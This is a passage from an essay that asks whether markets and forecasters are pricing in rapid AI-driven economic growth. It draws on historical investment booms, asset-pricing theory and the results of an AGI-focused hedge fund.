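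Careers also can't explain why economists and technologists fail to persuade each other in private. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that they stay far apart even when somebody pays them to find common ground. Its author, one of the skeptics, suspects that they begin with different beliefs about how the world changes. The superforecasters in Karger and colleagues' survey, who built their reputations on accuracy rather than economic theory, expected the same growth as the economists.

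AI companies have the opposite incentive, because a chief executive who says that AI will do most human work attracts investors, employees and customers. This is a good reason to discount the companies' predictions, but how much to discount them depends on their record. In Todd's comparison, company leaders predicted AI's abilities more accurately than the superforecasters, who did not have this incentive. The company leaders' predictions about growth can't be checked yet, because the dates have not arrived.

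### COVID-19, the internet and the railways

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic is often cited as an example of investors ignoring an exponential process. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020, yet the S&P 500 reached a record on 19 February and then fell 34% in just over a month. But Stefano Ramelli and Alexander Wagner studied individual share prices in 2020 and found that investors had reacted early to part of the news. From 20 January, shares in American companies that traded heavily with China did worse than others. Investors treated the virus as a Chinese problem until late February, when they began to mark down companies everywhere that had large debts and little cash.

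In early 2020, investors were a few weeks late to recognize how far COVID-19 would spread. Someone who understood the virus could have made a fortune in that time, which counts against a strong belief in efficient markets. But containment had worked against SARS in 2003, so stock prices in February were not obviously unreasonable. The S&P 500 was also back at a record by August, so investors who bet on a long collapse were wrong too. A month's delay in 2020 is weak evidence that investors would be years late in recognizing the effects of AI, which they discuss every day.

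During the internet boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, investors recognized that the internet would matter but paid too much for shares in internet companies. The Nasdaq index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and took 15 years to regain its peak. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value, although the company later became one of the largest in the world. Investors had misjudged how soon most internet companies would earn money, and which ones would.

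Informed traders did not correct those prices. Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel reported in 2004 that hedge funds had held large amounts of technology shares during the boom and sold many of them before prices fell. This earned them more than betting against the shares would have. Tiger Management, a fund that mostly avoided technology shares, lost so many clients that it announced its closure in March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked. Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson argued in 2003 that pessimists found internet shares hard to borrow and sell short, so optimists set the price until company insiders became free to sell. The price of Anthropic's small offering could similarly reflect mostly its most eager buyers until more shares reach the market.

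British investors had made much the same mistake with railways. According to the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, spending on new lines reached about 7% of national income in 1847. That is roughly three times the share of US output that five technology companies are spending in 2026. Railway shares lost about two thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. The railways transformed the country, but competing lines and high building costs left little profit for investors.

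Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argued in 2009 that rational investors could produce busts like these two, even though both look like errors afterwards. Nobody knows at first how productive a new technology will be, and that uncertainty raises share prices. In the earlier formula, price = D/(r − g), a company with r at 8% and g at 3% is worth 20 times its dividend. If g is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the average value is 23.8 times the dividend, because the higher growth rate raises the value by more than the lower rate reduces it.

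While a new technology is used on a small scale, its failure would hurt only a few investors. As the whole economy comes to rely on it, its failure would hurt everyone, so investors demand a higher return for holding the shares and prices fall. In this model, shares in innovative companies can crash because the technology is succeeding. Pástor and Veronesi found price movements consistent with the model during the spread of American railways before 1861 and of the internet between 1992 and 2005. The theory is hard to test further because it applies only to the few technological revolutions that succeeded, but it is still a good reason not to treat every boom and bust as proof that investors were foolish.

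Investors did not overlook the technology in any of these booms. If AI follows the same pattern, AI shares are more likely to be overpriced than underpriced. These cases provide less evidence about bonds. Real yields were high in January 2000, which is consistent with investors expecting fast growth to last, and those expectations proved too high. The opposite error, pricing in far too little growth from a widely discussed technology, would be new.

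### Why believers are not all rich

Markets can absorb information quickly. When the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, shares in Morton Thiokol, which had made the faulty booster rocket, fell about 12% that day, while the other main contractors lost around 3%. An official inquiry took months to conclude that the booster was at fault. Chow and colleagues use this case to argue that anyone confident of fast AI progress should either take a large position or become less confident. The safety researcher Paul Christiano has said publicly that he bet against thirty-year government bonds. However, traders who guessed correctly about Challenger profited within hours. A forecast about growth in 2040 offers no such quick profit, so the case supports trusting prices when events will soon show whether they are right.

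Some believers have become rich. The best-known example is the fund Situational Awareness, because it was built around the arrival of AGI, according to Fortune (2026). *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) lists gains of 67%, 33% and 56% in the last three quarters of 2025, followed by 439% in the first half of 2026. At those rates, $1 invested in April 2025 became almost $19 by the end of June 2026. The fund then lost 65% in the third quarter, which reduced that $19 to about $6.50 and left anyone who had invested $1 at the end of June with 35 cents. These figures exclude a further fall in AI shares in October.

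The borrowing makes it hard to tell how much of this came from insight. If a fund holds shares worth four times its investors' money, a 25% rise doubles that money and a 25% fall wipes it out. Aswath Damodaran, whose valuation of Anthropic appeared earlier, argues that conviction, which investors usually treat as a virtue, leads them to borrow heavily and concentrate on a few positions until one bad month can ruin them (reported in Knab, 2026, *Damodaran on Situational Awareness*). Nearly all of the quarterly results also came from one bet on data-centre suppliers, so they are not separate successes. And Aschenbrenner is famous partly because he won, while investors who made equally bold bets on other technologies and lost attract little attention.

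Even if all the fund's profit came from insight, that insight was mostly about particular industries. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that by 2027 spending on AI infrastructure would rival the American defence budget and traditional software companies would struggle. Both predictions have largely come true, and investors who acted on them early did very well. But data-centre suppliers can multiply their profits, and software companies can lose theirs, while the economy grows at 2.5% a year. Growth over this period stayed close to economists' forecasts. The fund's record is therefore good evidence that markets underestimated demand for chips and electricity, but hardly any evidence that they have mispriced economy-wide growth. A profit from betting against long-term bonds would be more relevant, if yields rose because investors had come to expect faster growth.

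Aschenbrenner's forecast has become more extreme. In November 2026 he wrote to investors that "full-on superintelligence" would arrive in 2028 and that most of today's companies would lose their value before then (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). He favours Anthropic and robots, and expects Nvidia, gold and property to lose value. However, his fund has stopped borrowing and suspended short selling since July, so it can avoid Nvidia's shares but cannot bet against them.
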